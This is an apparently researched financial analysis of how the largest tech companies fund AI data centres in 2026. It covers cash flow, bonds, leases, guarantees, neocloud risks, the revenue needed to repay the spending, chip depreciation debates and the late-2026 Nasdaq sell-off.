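Until 2026 the four hyperscalers could pay for their data centres from the cash their businesses generated and have plenty left over. Fitzgerald puts their combined free cash flow at $209 billion in the year to September 2025 and $62 billion in the year to September 2026. The total for the year to June 2026 was still $151 billion, so most of the fall came in the last three months. Another three-month drop of that size would take the total to about minus $26 billion.

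The combined figure makes the companies' position look easier than it is, because Amazon can't spend Microsoft's spare cash. Free cash flow fell over the year by about $57 billion at Amazon and about $53 billion at Alphabet, which together made up three-quarters of the combined decline. Alphabet's free cash flow for the twelve months was still positive, at $19.7 billion, while Amazon's was negative $42.4 billion.

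The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects the gap to widen. In August it forecast that the five largest cloud companies (the four plus Oracle) would spend more than $1.2 trillion on capex in 2027 and generate about $1 trillion of cash, according to 观点网's *大摩：AI相关表外承诺规模突破3万亿美元* (2026). They would have to find the other $200 billion or so elsewhere. Each source of money puts the risk of a disappointing data centre on different people:

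| Source of money | Who loses if the data centre earns too little |
|---|---|
| Cash from operations | Shareholders, who could have had the money as dividends or share buybacks |
| Bonds | Shareholders first, and lenders only if the company can't repay |
| New shares | Old and new shareholders alike |
| Leases | The company until the lease ends, then the landlord |
| Joint ventures | The partners and their lenders, unless the company has guaranteed their money |
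| Supplier credit and customer prepayments | Suppliers and customers, if the company fails |

### Bonds and new shares

Alphabet has moved furthest towards outside money. In the third quarter it sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares, Rijo reports. It bought back no shares, though it had been buying them back a year earlier.

The $41.1 billion Alphabet raised was more than four times its third-quarter cash shortfall, so it was probably raising money ahead of time. Its annual plan implies capex of $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter. If operations again generate about $42 billion, it will be $21–31 billion short. The $32 billion it raised beyond the third quarter's shortfall is enough to cover that, before dividends and repayments of older debt.

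A company owes interest on its bonds however little its data centres earn, so its shareholders take the first losses. Lenders lose money only if the whole company gets into trouble, and the hyperscalers are far from that. Meta had about $80.9 billion of long-term debt at the end of September, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). Its operations would generate that much cash in about seven and a half months at the third quarter's pace.

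Lenders have still become more nervous. Investors can insure a company's debt with a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if the company defaults. On 22 October, the day after Meta's results, the price of five-year insurance on its debt reached a record 119.3 basis points, according to 信報's *Meta未來支出承諾激增至8250億美元 股價瀉逾7%*. At that price, insuring $10 million of Meta's debt cost about $119,000 a year.

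That price gives a rough upper limit on how likely investors thought a default was. Under the common assumption that lenders would get back 40% of their money, the insurer would lose 60% of the insured amount. At 1.193% a year, it would break even if the chance of default were about 2% a year. Investors' actual estimate must have been lower, because sellers of insurance also want to be paid for taking the risk. Meta had just been ordered to pay $25 billion in New Mexico, which may also have raised the price. But insurance on Oracle, Microsoft and the chipmaker Broadcom became more expensive at the same time, and none of them had Meta's legal problems.

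A company that sells new shares pays no interest on the money and never has to repay it, but its existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company. For Alphabet this reduction was small, because the $12.4 billion was only about 0.3% of its market value before the October fall. The new shareholders will also share any losses on the data centres.

Meta has prepared to do the same with a new class of non-voting shares, announced with its October results, which it could use for acquisitions and other spending. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) describes a second purpose, protecting Mark Zuckerberg's control of the company. Selling ordinary voting shares would dilute his voting power. Buyers of the new shares will bear the same financial risk as other shareholders but have no say in how much Meta builds.

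### Leases and joint ventures

When a technology company leases a data centre, a landlord borrows the money to build it and the company promises to pay rent for a fixed period. The landlord's lenders look mainly at who the tenant is, so a building that Meta or Microsoft has agreed to rent is much easier to finance than one without a tenant. The tenant owes rent for the whole lease, even if it has no use for the building. When the lease ends, the landlord has to find another tenant, so a short lease leaves the landlord with more of the risk.

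Meta is building a huge data centre called Hyperion in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own most of the project, and the joint venture sold about $27 billion of bonds to pay for construction. These details come from a Wall Street Journal analysis relayed in 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026). Meta plans to rent the site from 2029, for four years at first, with options to extend to 20.

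Fitzgerald reports that Meta owns 20% of this project and of another in Texas, which it will start renting in 2028. Together the two should cost $41 billion, so Meta's share is about $8.2 billion, and other investors and lenders provide the remaining $33 billion or so.

Meta has initially committed to pay about $12.3 billion in rent for the Louisiana data centre, or roughly $3 billion a year for four years. That is less than half of what the bondholders lent, even before interest. They accepted this because Meta also promised to compensate them for losses if it doesn't stay for the full 20 years.

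If, for example, Meta left in 2033 when the venture still owed $24 billion, and the site sold for $14 billion, the bondholders would be $10 billion short. Under a guarantee that covered the whole loss, Meta would pay them that $10 billion. The option to leave after four years would then be worth little to Meta in a slump in demand for data centres, when it would most want to leave, because nobody else would pay much for the site. As described, the guarantee protects bondholders, so Blue Owl's investors could still lose their stake.

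Meta considers such a payment unlikely and hasn't recorded it as a liability. The rent isn't on its balance sheet either, since accounting rules put a lease there only when it begins. Meta discloses both commitments in its filings, but the $80.9 billion of debt on its balance sheet doesn't include the project, even though Meta still bears most of the risk.

Alphabet has similarly guaranteed $98.5 billion of what other companies owe on data centres and power equipment, on top of its own commitments, Rijo found in Alphabet's quarterly filing. If the tenant of such a data centre stops paying, Alphabet has to pay instead. The guarantees help smaller builders borrow, and they cost Alphabet almost nothing while AI companies are doing well. But tenants are most likely to stop paying when demand for computing is weak, which is also when Alphabet's own data centres would be earning less.

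These guarantees seem to have grown very quickly. The *Commitments and Contingencies* note in Alphabet's 2025 accounts lists a maximum of $5.7 billion in guarantees for power-related equipment. That figure may cover fewer kinds of guarantee than the $98.5 billion, so the increase could be smaller than it looks.

Oracle's free cash flow turned negative before that of any of the other companies. The company plans to use supplier financing, which lets it pay for equipment later, and customer prepayments, which bring in money earlier, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Both reduce how much Oracle must borrow at the start of a project. Oracle expects positive free cash flow again in 2028.

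### What $3 trillion of commitments means

Besides what they have already spent or borrowed, the companies have signed contracts for years of future spending. At the end of October, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of these commitments at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not yet begun and $1.9 trillion is for other orders, such as equipment and energy. Alphabet and Meta account for roughly 60% of the total.

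Two counts published in August had also reached about $3 trillion, which makes it look as if nothing changed in the autumn. They covered more companies:

| Count | Companies | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, August | The same five, plus Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and SpaceX | about $3tn |
| Morgan Stanley, August | The same five, plus Nvidia and Broadcom | more than $3.1tn |
| Bloomberg, October | Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | more than $3tn |

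Morgan Stanley's total covers fewer companies than the Journal's but is higher, probably because it included guarantees and other support for third parties. Bloomberg's July count of $2.4 trillion left out Oracle, so part of the increase since then comes from adding Oracle.

Meta's filings show the growth in commitments more clearly. Its leases not yet begun and its non-cancellable contracts rose from about $421 billion at the end of March to $810 billion at the end of September. Its total commitments, including a cloud deal worth up to $14.7 billion, rose from about $700 billion to $825 billion between the end of June and the end of September. That increase was more than three times Meta's capex for the quarter. Leases grew by only about $9 billion, so almost all of the increase came from purchase contracts.

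Adding these sums to annual capex counts some of the same money twice. If a company signs a $30 billion order in 2026 for chips that arrive in equal batches over the next three years, it has a $30 billion commitment when it signs and reports $10 billion of capex in each of those three years. Adding the two gives $60 billion, although the company spends only $30 billion.

The contracts also run for very different periods, from orders due within months to some Meta leases that last 30 years. The totals add up the payments at face value, though a payment due in 2050 is much less of a burden than one due next year. A lease costing $1 billion a year for 30 years adds $30 billion to the total, but at 5% interest, about $15.4 billion set aside today would cover every payment.

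Some of the money, such as payments for electricity and rented cloud computing, will never count as capex. The totals also include headsets and smart glasses at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon. They leave out debts and leases already on the balance sheet, so they don't show everything the companies owe. The Journal calculated that its nine companies' commitments were about three times their existing lease liabilities and long-term borrowing.

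The payments due soonest are the best guide to the strain on cash. 金融界 reports that Meta must pay about $121.4 billion in 2027 under its purchase contracts, up from $81.7 billion three months earlier. Meta plans $135–145 billion of capex in 2026, so it has already committed to a large part of its 2027 spending, though some of these payments are for electricity and cloud services.

The companies may be able to avoid paying some of the $3 trillion. Meta generally can't end its $454.5 billion of purchase contracts on its own, but the $14.7 billion cloud deal is more flexible because Meta may owe less if the supplier sells the capacity to someone else. In a slump, companies could also try to sublet buildings or resell computing, but others would have spare capacity at the same time.

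Companies can delay spending more easily than they can cancel it. Supplier delays moved $5 billion of Microsoft's spending out of 2026 without anybody cancelling a contract. A buyer and a supplier can also agree to a later delivery when neither is ready. Companies keep some plans out of their commitments by holding options, as Microsoft has been doing with the neoclouds, which they can use or drop as demand becomes clearer.

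### Can the largest companies keep raising money?

"We can fund this plan," Andy Jassy told analysts in October, referring to Amazon's growth in AI. On the current figures, he is probably right. Amazon's 2026 spending plan exceeds its operating cash flow over the past year by about $50 billion, which is large but well within what a company of its size can borrow.

Interest would at first be a small burden for the group as a whole. If the five cloud companies borrowed the entire $200 billion shortfall implied by Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2027, at an illustrative 5%, they would pay an extra $10 billion a year, about 1% of their expected operating cash flow. Each further year of borrowing the same amount would add another $10 billion to the annual interest bill.

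But Jassy's answer leaves out the cost of the money. A data centre that earns 8% a year on its cost is worth building if the money costs 5%, but not if it costs 9%. In principle the same is true of a company's own cash, since shareholders could invest it elsewhere. In practice managers can spend that cash for years without asking anyone, whereas bond investors set a new price each time the company borrows. Morgan Stanley similarly said that the projects' economics would increasingly depend on the cost of outside capital, according to 金融界's *摩根士丹利研报，七家科技巨头，AI表外承诺超3.1万亿美元* (2026).

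Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that heavy borrowing by technology companies could also raise the cost of capital for other businesses. Lenders have limited money, so a factory owner competing with Alphabet for it may have to offer a higher rate. Tomic raised this only as a possibility, and the effect depends on how much extra saving the higher rates attract.

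### Why neoclouds are more exposed

Neoclouds, which have no older business to fund them, typically sign up a large customer, borrow against the contract, buy the chips and repay the loan from the rent. This lets a small company build quickly but leaves little room for error.

A hypothetical neocloud spends $10 billion on a data centre, borrowing $8 billion of it at 9%. Once open, the data centre earns $1 billion a year after running costs and wear on the equipment, but before interest.

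| | Earned in the first year | Interest | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens on time, borrowing at 9% | $1,000m | $720m | $280m |
| Opens on time, borrowing at 10% | $1,000m | $800m | $200m |
| Opens three months late, borrowing at 9% | $750m | $720m | $30m |

One extra percentage point of interest cuts what is left by 29%, and a three-month delay cuts it by almost 90%. If a hyperscaler paid for the same building with its own cash, the delay would take only a quarter of the building's first-year earnings, and the interest rate wouldn't affect them.

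In 2026 neoclouds had trouble both borrowing and selling shares. Investors have worried about their funding since US interest rates rose late in the summer, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). On 5 November the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years reached a record. By then, CoreWeave's and Nebius's shares had lost at least half their value in a month. When a company's share price halves, it has to sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount, so it relies more on lenders just as they are asking for higher rates.

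Microsoft had promised more than $80 billion to rent computing from Oracle, CoreWeave, Nscale and Nebius, according to 财闻's *微软重估AI算力租赁策略* (2026). 格隆汇's *微软已退出三个Nscale项目* (2026) reports that by early November Microsoft had tightened its oversight of projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale because of late deliveries and rising costs, and had left three of Nscale's projects. A data centre that IREN is building in Texas may be weeks or months late. Microsoft was also considering whether to sign any new agreements with such companies, according to EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026).

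Closer oversight isn't necessarily bad for the neoclouds, because a customer that sends engineers to check on a building presumably still wants it, and the pressure might get it finished sooner. Losing the customer is more serious. According to a Telegraph report relayed by Dina (2026) in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*, Microsoft withdrew as main tenant of Nscale's planned data centre in Essex, where the grid connection was running late, while Nscale was preparing to raise $3 billion by listing its shares. New investors would be buying a share of Nscale's future rents, which Microsoft's commitment had made credible.

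Microsoft also turned down an option to more than double the capacity it rents from Nscale in Texas. The extra business could have brought Nscale tens of billions of dollars, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale* (2026), which cites Reuters. A neocloud that hopes for such an expansion may have to pay to reserve land and power before the hyperscaler decides whether to go ahead.

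Lenders also worry about older chips, because a neocloud's loan may outlast its first contract. Microsoft let a deal to rent AI computing from Oracle lapse, partly because the hardware used older Nvidia chips and no longer met its specifications, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). If other tenants did the same, neoclouds could still have loans to repay on chips that nobody would rent at the old price.

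Oracle replied that demand for older chips remains strong. In September it said it was renewing contracts for four-year-old GPUs at 20% more than the original price. Those customers chose to stay, so their renewals are weaker evidence of what Oracle will get for the machines Microsoft gave up. Still, prices for four-year-old chips would be unlikely to rise in a glut. As long as the higher prices last, a neocloud that loses Microsoft has a fair chance of finding another tenant if its data centre is finished.

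## How much would the spending have to earn to pay off?

To earn a 10% return, each $100 billion of AI capital spending has to bring in about $25 billion a year in computing revenue if the servers last six years, or about $36 billion if they last three. At those rates, the four hyperscalers' planned 2026 spending has to bring in roughly $183–265 billion a year, on top of what equipment from earlier years has to earn.

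### A $100 billion example

Suppose a company divides $100 billion the way Alphabet does, spending $65 billion on servers and networking equipment and $35 billion on data centres. The servers and networking equipment have useful lives of six years. Suppose also that the data centres last 20 years, which is the typical figure for the buildings according to *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026).

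The servers depreciate by $10.8 billion a year and the data centres by $1.75 billion, for a total of about $12.6 billion. If the servers lasted four years, the annual total would be $18 billion.

Investors also want a return on the money tied up in the project, assumed here to be 10% a year before tax. As with a mortgage, equal yearly payments cover the cost of the servers over six years and the buildings over 20, plus 10% interest on the unpaid balance. Because that balance shrinks every year, the return averages about $6.5 billion a year, less than 10% of the original $100 billion.

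The revenue also has to cover running costs. Lee and Greenbaum's assumptions about Nvidia's newest chips imply that a gigawatt of them costs about $45 billion, including the buildings and power supply. So $100 billion buys about 2.2 gigawatts of chips, which draw about 2.7 gigawatts with their cooling. If they run at full power all year and electricity costs eight cents a kilowatt-hour, the annual electricity bill is just under $2 billion. The example adds a guess of $4 billion a year for staff, repairs, software, sales and overheads, though a company with a large sales force could easily spend more.

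| Per year, for $100 billion of capex | Servers last six years | Four years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $12.6bn | $18.0bn | $23.4bn |
| Return on the money tied up | $6.5bn | $6.6bn | $6.8bn |
| Running costs | $6bn | $6bn | $6bn |
| Revenue needed | about $25bn | about $31bn | about $36bn |

The revenue needed depends less on the required return than on how long the servers last. If they last six years, a 5% return requires about $22 billion of revenue and a 15% return requires about $29 billion.

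The example also assumes that the equipment starts earning as soon as the company pays for it. But AWS pays for land, chips and buildings six to 24 months before it can bill customers, according to Andy Jassy's April shareholder letter. A one-year wait adds about $1.9 billion to the revenue needed. If customers use only 80% of the computing capacity, the company must charge 25% more for each hour they use to earn the same revenue.

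The hyperscalers' combined 2026 spending plans have a midpoint of $730 billion. To pay off, that spending would have to earn $183 billion a year if the servers last six years, or $224 billion a year if they last four. These figures are somewhat too high for AI alone, because the plans also include Amazon's warehouses and robots.

### What other people have calculated

The best-known estimate, from David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, is that the spending would have to earn $1.5 trillion. In *AI's $1.5T Question*, Cahn (2026) starts with the annual rate of data centre sales that Nvidia should reach by the fourth quarter. He doubles it to cover buildings, power and everything else besides the chips, then doubles it again to allow for a 50% margin, shared between the cloud company and the company that sells the AI product.

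This figure is what end customers would have to pay over the life of the equipment bought in one year, though people often take it for an annual figure. If servers last six years, it comes to about $250 billion a year. That is still more than the $183 billion in the example, mainly because Cahn counts everything end customers pay, including the part the AI company keeps. The two figures would roughly agree if three-quarters of the customers' money went to computing.

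Cahn's earlier estimates of the revenue needed were $200 billion in September 2023, $600 billion in June 2024 and $840 billion in June 2025. Each covers a different year's spending, so they can be added together. All the equipment bought since ChatGPT's launch would have to earn roughly $3 trillion over its lifetime, or a little over $500 billion a year if customers pay it over six years. Cahn expects the method to increasingly underestimate the revenue needed, because it leaves out Google's own chips and doesn't account for more expensive memory.

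The consultancy Bain's estimate is much higher. In September 2026 it estimated that AI would need $6 trillion of revenue a year by 2031, according to Dina (2026), in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*. A year earlier, in *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025), Bain had estimated that $2 trillion a year would be needed by 2030 and expected the industry to fall $800 billion short.

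The $6 trillion is probably more than the industry needs to break even. Bain expects annual spending on AI infrastructure to reach as much as $1.5 trillion by 2031, according to The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026), so the estimate allows four dollars of revenue for every dollar spent that year. That ratio looks like a judgement about how much of its revenue an industry can comfortably reinvest. In Lee and Greenbaum's baseline, the world spends $7.6 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2026 and 2031. If each $100 billion of equipment has to earn $25 billion a year, all of it would have to earn about $1.9 trillion a year. If computing takes three-quarters of what customers pay, they would have to pay about $2.5 trillion a year.

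Bain thinks existing uses of AI could bring in $1.2–1.8 trillion a year, according to Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031*. If AI has to earn $6 trillion a year, more than two-thirds of that would have to come from products nobody sells yet. If it has to earn $2.5 trillion, the share would be about 30% to 50%.

### How much does AI earn now?

Estimates of how much revenue AI earns vary even more than estimates of how much it needs to earn. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four of them. The venture firm Menlo Ventures estimated that American businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, while the research firm Gartner forecast $1.478 trillion of AI spending worldwide for the same year. Gartner's total is too broad to use as a measure of AI revenue. The most useful of the four for this purpose is the total annualized revenue that AI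 vendors have disclosed, which was $100–135 billion worldwide as of May 2026.

The total was probably higher by the autumn. OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, and Cahn had heard in July that Anthropic's was $60 billion. Those two alone would reach the lower half of the May range, though Anthropic's figure is a rumour and the two companies count sales differently. Adding all of Microsoft's AI revenue would count some of OpenAI's sales twice.

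Revenue would have to grow roughly four- or fivefold, from $100–135 billion to the $500 billion a year in Cahn's cumulative estimate. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor's blog post from March, also concluded that revenue had to grow fivefold within five years. Its headline figure, that hyperscalers were spending $12 for each dollar of AI revenue, sounds worse than it is. In the $100 billion example, a company spends $4 for each dollar of annual revenue even when the project earns its 10%. The ratio is higher when spending is growing quickly, because the revenue comes from the smaller amount of equipment bought earlier.

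Whether customers will pay four or five times as much depends on what they get for it. Spread across 200 million office workers, Cahn's $250 billion a year comes to $1,250 each. To cover that for an employee who costs $60,000 a year, AI would have to save about 2% of working time, or 50 minutes a week. Many people who use AI at work would say it already does. But saved time raises profit only if the employer gets more work done or pays for fewer hours, and an employer won't give the whole gain to a software supplier.

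Bain's $6 trillion would come to $30,000 for each of the same workers, half of what they cost to employ. That helps explain why *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026), Bain's own summary, argues that productivity gains won't be enough and that AI must create new sources of growth. There is still little direct evidence of profit from either source. In March, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reported that market analysts could not yet connect AI investment with appreciable returns. Cahn thinks programming has since become the clearest way to earn the money back.

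### How long does an AI chip last?

Michael Burry, who made a fortune betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, says technology companies exaggerate their profits by assuming that their chips last longer than they do. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that it would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*). Burry thinks Nvidia releases new chips so quickly that the old ones are worth running for only two or three years, not the five or six that companies assume.

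Burry made his estimate in November 2025, and the same reasoning now gives a larger number. If 65% of the hyperscalers' 2026 capex goes on servers, those servers would depreciate by $79 billion a year over six-year lives, or $158 billion a year over three-year lives. The shorter lives would add $158 billion of depreciation across 2027 and 2028 on that one year's purchases, almost as much as Burry's total for three years.

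The word "fraud" is hard to defend. Usvyatsky (2025) explains in *Depreciation of GPUs* that American accounting rules treat an asset's useful life as management's estimate of how long the company itself will use it. When the estimate changes, the company applies the new one from then on, and its auditor has to agree. The old estimate counts as an error only if it was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time. Usvyatsky adds that the companies chose their longer useful lives when most of their equipment was ordinary servers, so the fair complaint is that they didn't reconsider when AI chips took over. She expects companies that use a six-year life to shorten it to five.

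In January 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. This added $1.4 billion to its 2025 depreciation, according to Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. Meta faced the same new chips but extended the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which cut its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion, according to a table by the research company Hudson Labs. Two companies can reasonably use similar machines for different lengths of time, but an investor comparing their profits has to adjust for the difference.

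The largest depreciation change of 2026 was Microsoft's decision to depreciate data centres over 25 years instead of 15. Applied to the example's $35 billion of data centres, it would lower annual depreciation by only $0.9 billion. Cutting server lives from six years to four would raise the example's annual depreciation by $5.4 billion.

Nvidia answered Burry in a seven-page memo to analysts, arguing that customers were still making heavy use of its A100 chips, which came out in 2020 (Dubach, *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*). At a conference on 18 November 2026, Satya Nadella said that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer, according to *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026).

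MBI Deep Dives' *The Depreciation Battleground*, an investor's reply to Burry, explains how companies keep using old chips. Companies train their most advanced models on the newest chips. When better chips arrive, they use the older ones to answer users' requests, and later to run bulk jobs that nobody is waiting for. YouTube, for example, could use old chips overnight to index its new videos, and it wouldn't matter if the job took 40 minutes longer.

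The same article accepts part of Burry's case. A chip earns most in its first years, while companies usually charge an equal share of its cost every year. If a server brings in half its lifetime income in the first two of six years, the accounts charge only a third of its cost against that income. This overstates early profits even if six years is the correct estimate of the server's useful life. Because so much of the hyperscalers' equipment is new, it also makes their current results look better than they should.

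### What rents for old chips show

Rental prices are outsiders' best evidence of what old chips are worth. In May, Lee and Greenbaum found that rents for the A100 and its successor, the H100, were high enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. Duprey reports that in November Carmen Li, who runs the price-tracking company Silicon Data, said rents for certain older chips were rising even as new ones arrived. Oracle's customers had also renewed their rentals of four-year-old chips at higher prices.

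This counts against the claim that chips are worthless after two or three years. It is weaker evidence about the chips companies are buying now, because computing is so scarce. When new chips are hard to get, customers will pay well for old ones. Once new chips are plentiful, an old chip can't rent for more than it would cost to do the same work on a new one, so its rent has to fall if new chips do the work for less, however well it still runs. Nvidia said in August that it expects supply to remain tight until at least January 2028, the end of its fiscal 2028. Duprey notes that Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, could ease the shortage.

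Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates makes the most detailed case for short hardware lives, which Tully (2026) reports in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*. He calculated that an H100 chip made a profit of $36,000 in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, and concluded that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years.

The chip can still be worth running despite that loss, because Brightman's definition of obsolescence counts depreciation and the cost of capital, which the owner has already spent. If the chip cost $40,000 and the loss includes $8,000 of depreciation, it still brings in $3,600 more than it costs to run. The owner would replace it early only if a new chip could earn enough extra from the same electricity and floor space to cover its own price. Because power is scarce, that will sometimes happen. The second-year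 profit also weakens the argument that returns must be poor, since a chip that earns $36,000 in one year can recover its purchase price in less than three years.

Brightman also says that only about a third of the spending adds capacity, while the rest replaces obsolete equipment. That can't literally be true yet. Two-thirds of $730 billion is $487 billion, and the four companies' capital spending in 2024 totaled only about $250 billion, so they don't own enough old equipment to need that much replacing. It could become true by 2029 if the servers they bought in 2026 last only three years.

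### Why the returns are hard to see

Rajgopal, an accounting researcher, separates three questions that people in this debate tend to mix up: whether companies spread the cost of chips over too many years, how much they must spend just to keep up, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to finance. A company could depreciate its chips over the right number of years and still have made a bad investment. Published accounts help somewhat with the first question and much less with the third.

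Much of the benefit appears as advertising revenue. If every $100 billion of spending has to bring in $25 billion a year, Meta's planned 2026 capex of about $140 billion has to bring in $35 billion a year. Meta's revenue in the third quarter was about $13 billion higher than a year earlier, or $53 billion at an annual rate. The year's spending could therefore pay off if AI produced two-thirds of growth on that scale, and could fail if it produced a quarter. Meta can test how much AI contributes by showing some users adverts chosen by an older system, but outsiders can't tell what Meta would have earned without the new chips.

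Revenue also lags the spending. Jassy told shareholders in his letter that Amazon would earn money from much of AWS's 2026 capex in 2027 and 2028. In a passage quoted in *Andy Jassy Talks AWS AI Revenues* (2026), he said the returns become attractive "a couple years after being in service". Meta told investors in October that its Muse models should become profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale", as quoted by Fitzgerald. These companies would therefore report low returns in 2026 whether their plans were working or failing.

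Amazon at least has some evidence that the revenue will come. Jassy wrote that customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the AWS capacity Amazon was building in 2026. He also says that customers who buy AI services buy more ordinary storage and computing too. If so, counting only AI revenue understates what the spending brings in.

The return on AI spending is hardest to measure when the spending prevents a loss. For example, a search business might make a profit of $100 billion a year, which would fall to $80 billion without AI but stay at $100 billion with it, after all the costs. The spending would be worth $20 billion a year to the company even though profit hadn't risen. Brightman thinks this describes all four hyperscalers, which are spending to protect cloud computing, office software, search and social media. Each may be right to spend, since not spending would be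 worse. But their shareholders would still be putting in hundreds of billions of dollars just to maintain existing profits, and if all four spend to take customers from one another, much of the benefit goes to the customers.

### What a chip earns after its third year

The best argument for high returns is based on sales already made. In the third quarter, AWS, Azure and Google Cloud together had about $39 billion more revenue than a year earlier, an increase of $158 billion at an annual rate. Their parent companies' 2025 capex was roughly $350 billion, which has to earn a little under $90 billion a year to pay off. Even if a good part of the growth had nothing to do with AI, the equipment seems to be earning enough so far. AWS's 39% operating margin is consistent with this, since the $100 billion example requires an average margin of only about 26%.

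The three companies plan to spend about $590 billion in 2026, which would have to earn another $148 billion a year to pay off. That would require cloud revenue to grow by about as many dollars as it did over the past year. This seems plausible, since customers are waiting for capacity and AWS expects growth of more than 40%. If the old servers also keep earning for six years or longer, returns would be well above 10%.

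The best argument for poor returns is that this revenue depends on a shortage and on a few customers, above all OpenAI, that can't yet cover their own costs. Reports of a shortage are little help in predicting how long demand will last. MBI Deep Dives repeats Burry's example of Cisco, the network equipment maker, whose chief strategy officer said in November 2000, eight months after technology shares had peaked, "We haven't seen any sign of a slowdown".

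AI prices are also falling. Dubach argues in *AI Capex Arms Race* that this leaves expensive hardware less time to earn its money back, and that the original investors can lose heavily on equipment that proves useful to everyone else. Some of the gain has already gone to suppliers. Lee and Greenbaum put Nvidia's gross margin on data centre chips at about 75%, so about three-quarters of what a cloud company pays for them is margin that a cheaper chipmaker could undercut. A rival cloud company that buys later at lower prices can then charge less for computing.

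Both arguments can accept that new chips earn well today. They differ on how much a chip will earn, after running costs, from its fourth year onwards. In the example, $25 billion of revenue leaves $14.9 billion a year to pay for the servers once the company has covered running costs and the data centres. The return depends on how long that lasts:

| Years the servers keep earning at this rate | Result on the $65 billion of servers |
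|---|---|
| 3 | loses 31% of the cost |
| 4 | loses 8% of the cost |
| 5 | 4.8% a year |
| 6 | 10% a year |
| 7 | 13.5% a year |

In practice, a chip's earnings would decline gradually, and a chip that earns far more at the start can pay off in fewer years. Still, extending a chip's good years from four to six turns a loss into a reasonable return.

Outsiders can estimate this figure by multiplying the rent for chips of a given age by the share of hours that customers rent them, then subtracting electricity and upkeep. The first large test will come in 2027 and 2028, when the H100s that companies bought in 2023 and 2024 will be four years old, particularly if new chips are easier to get by then. Meta doesn't rent its chips to outsiders, so Rajgopal had to reconstruct its fleet from public statements and proposes that the company publish a table investors can check. If all four hyperscalers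 reported how many chips of each age they still run and how heavily they use them, investors would no longer have to guess from rents.

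## How much of the November crash came from doubts about returns?

Doubts about returns probably explain more of October's fall in technology shares than of the crash on 5 November. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly every company listed on the Nasdaq exchange, lost about 8% between its record close on 6 October and the election on 3 November. It lost another 4% over the next two days, and fear that Democratic victories would slow data centre building seems a better explanation for that drop. But each worry makes the other worse, and share prices only partly show how much each contributed.

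### From the record to the crash

| Date | Main news | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Record close | roughly 27,500 (estimate) |
| 22 October | Meta's results, published the evening before | −2.6%, to 26,009 |
| 30 October | Intel's weak forecast and Amazon's results | −2.9%, to 25,437 |
| 4 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | +1.4% |
| 5 November | Selling of AI shares spreads to the whole market | −5.5%, to roughly 24,300 (estimate) |

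On 22 October the selling was almost entirely in technology shares. Most American shares rose that day, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). Meta closed 7% lower. An index of chipmakers fell 6.7%, while Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, rose 5.6%, according to 楚楚's *纳指重挫近700点* (2026). Michael O'Rourke of the broker JonesTrading called it the year's broadest sell-off in AI shares and said future demand was hard to judge because Meta had not given longer-term spending guidance. Michael Antonelli of Baird, a wealth manager, thought investors were worrying again about how much credit the build-out needs.

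Intel led the fall on 30 October, when its shares lost 28.58% in their worst day since 1974. The "52-year low" in the headline of The Korea Daily's *Intel Stock Crash* (2026) refers to the size of that one-day loss, not to the share price.

Intel's fall is poor evidence of doubts about AI. The company had beaten earnings estimates, and its data centre revenue had risen nearly 80% to $7.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026). The weakness was in its personal computer business. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Falls Another 747 Points as Intel Is Way Outside* reports that Intel forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $15–16 billion, when analysts expected $17.3 billion. The AI boom may have contributed indirectly by raising the price of memory chips, and therefore of PCs.

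Still, investors sold other AI shares too, and Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in value that day. Adam Turnquist of LPL Financial told Kiplinger that AI spending and rising financing costs had been weighing on the largest technology companies for two weeks. Amazon had been down about 7% in after-hours trading but closed only 1.4% lower on a bad day for the market, so most of the initial alarm about its results had faded.

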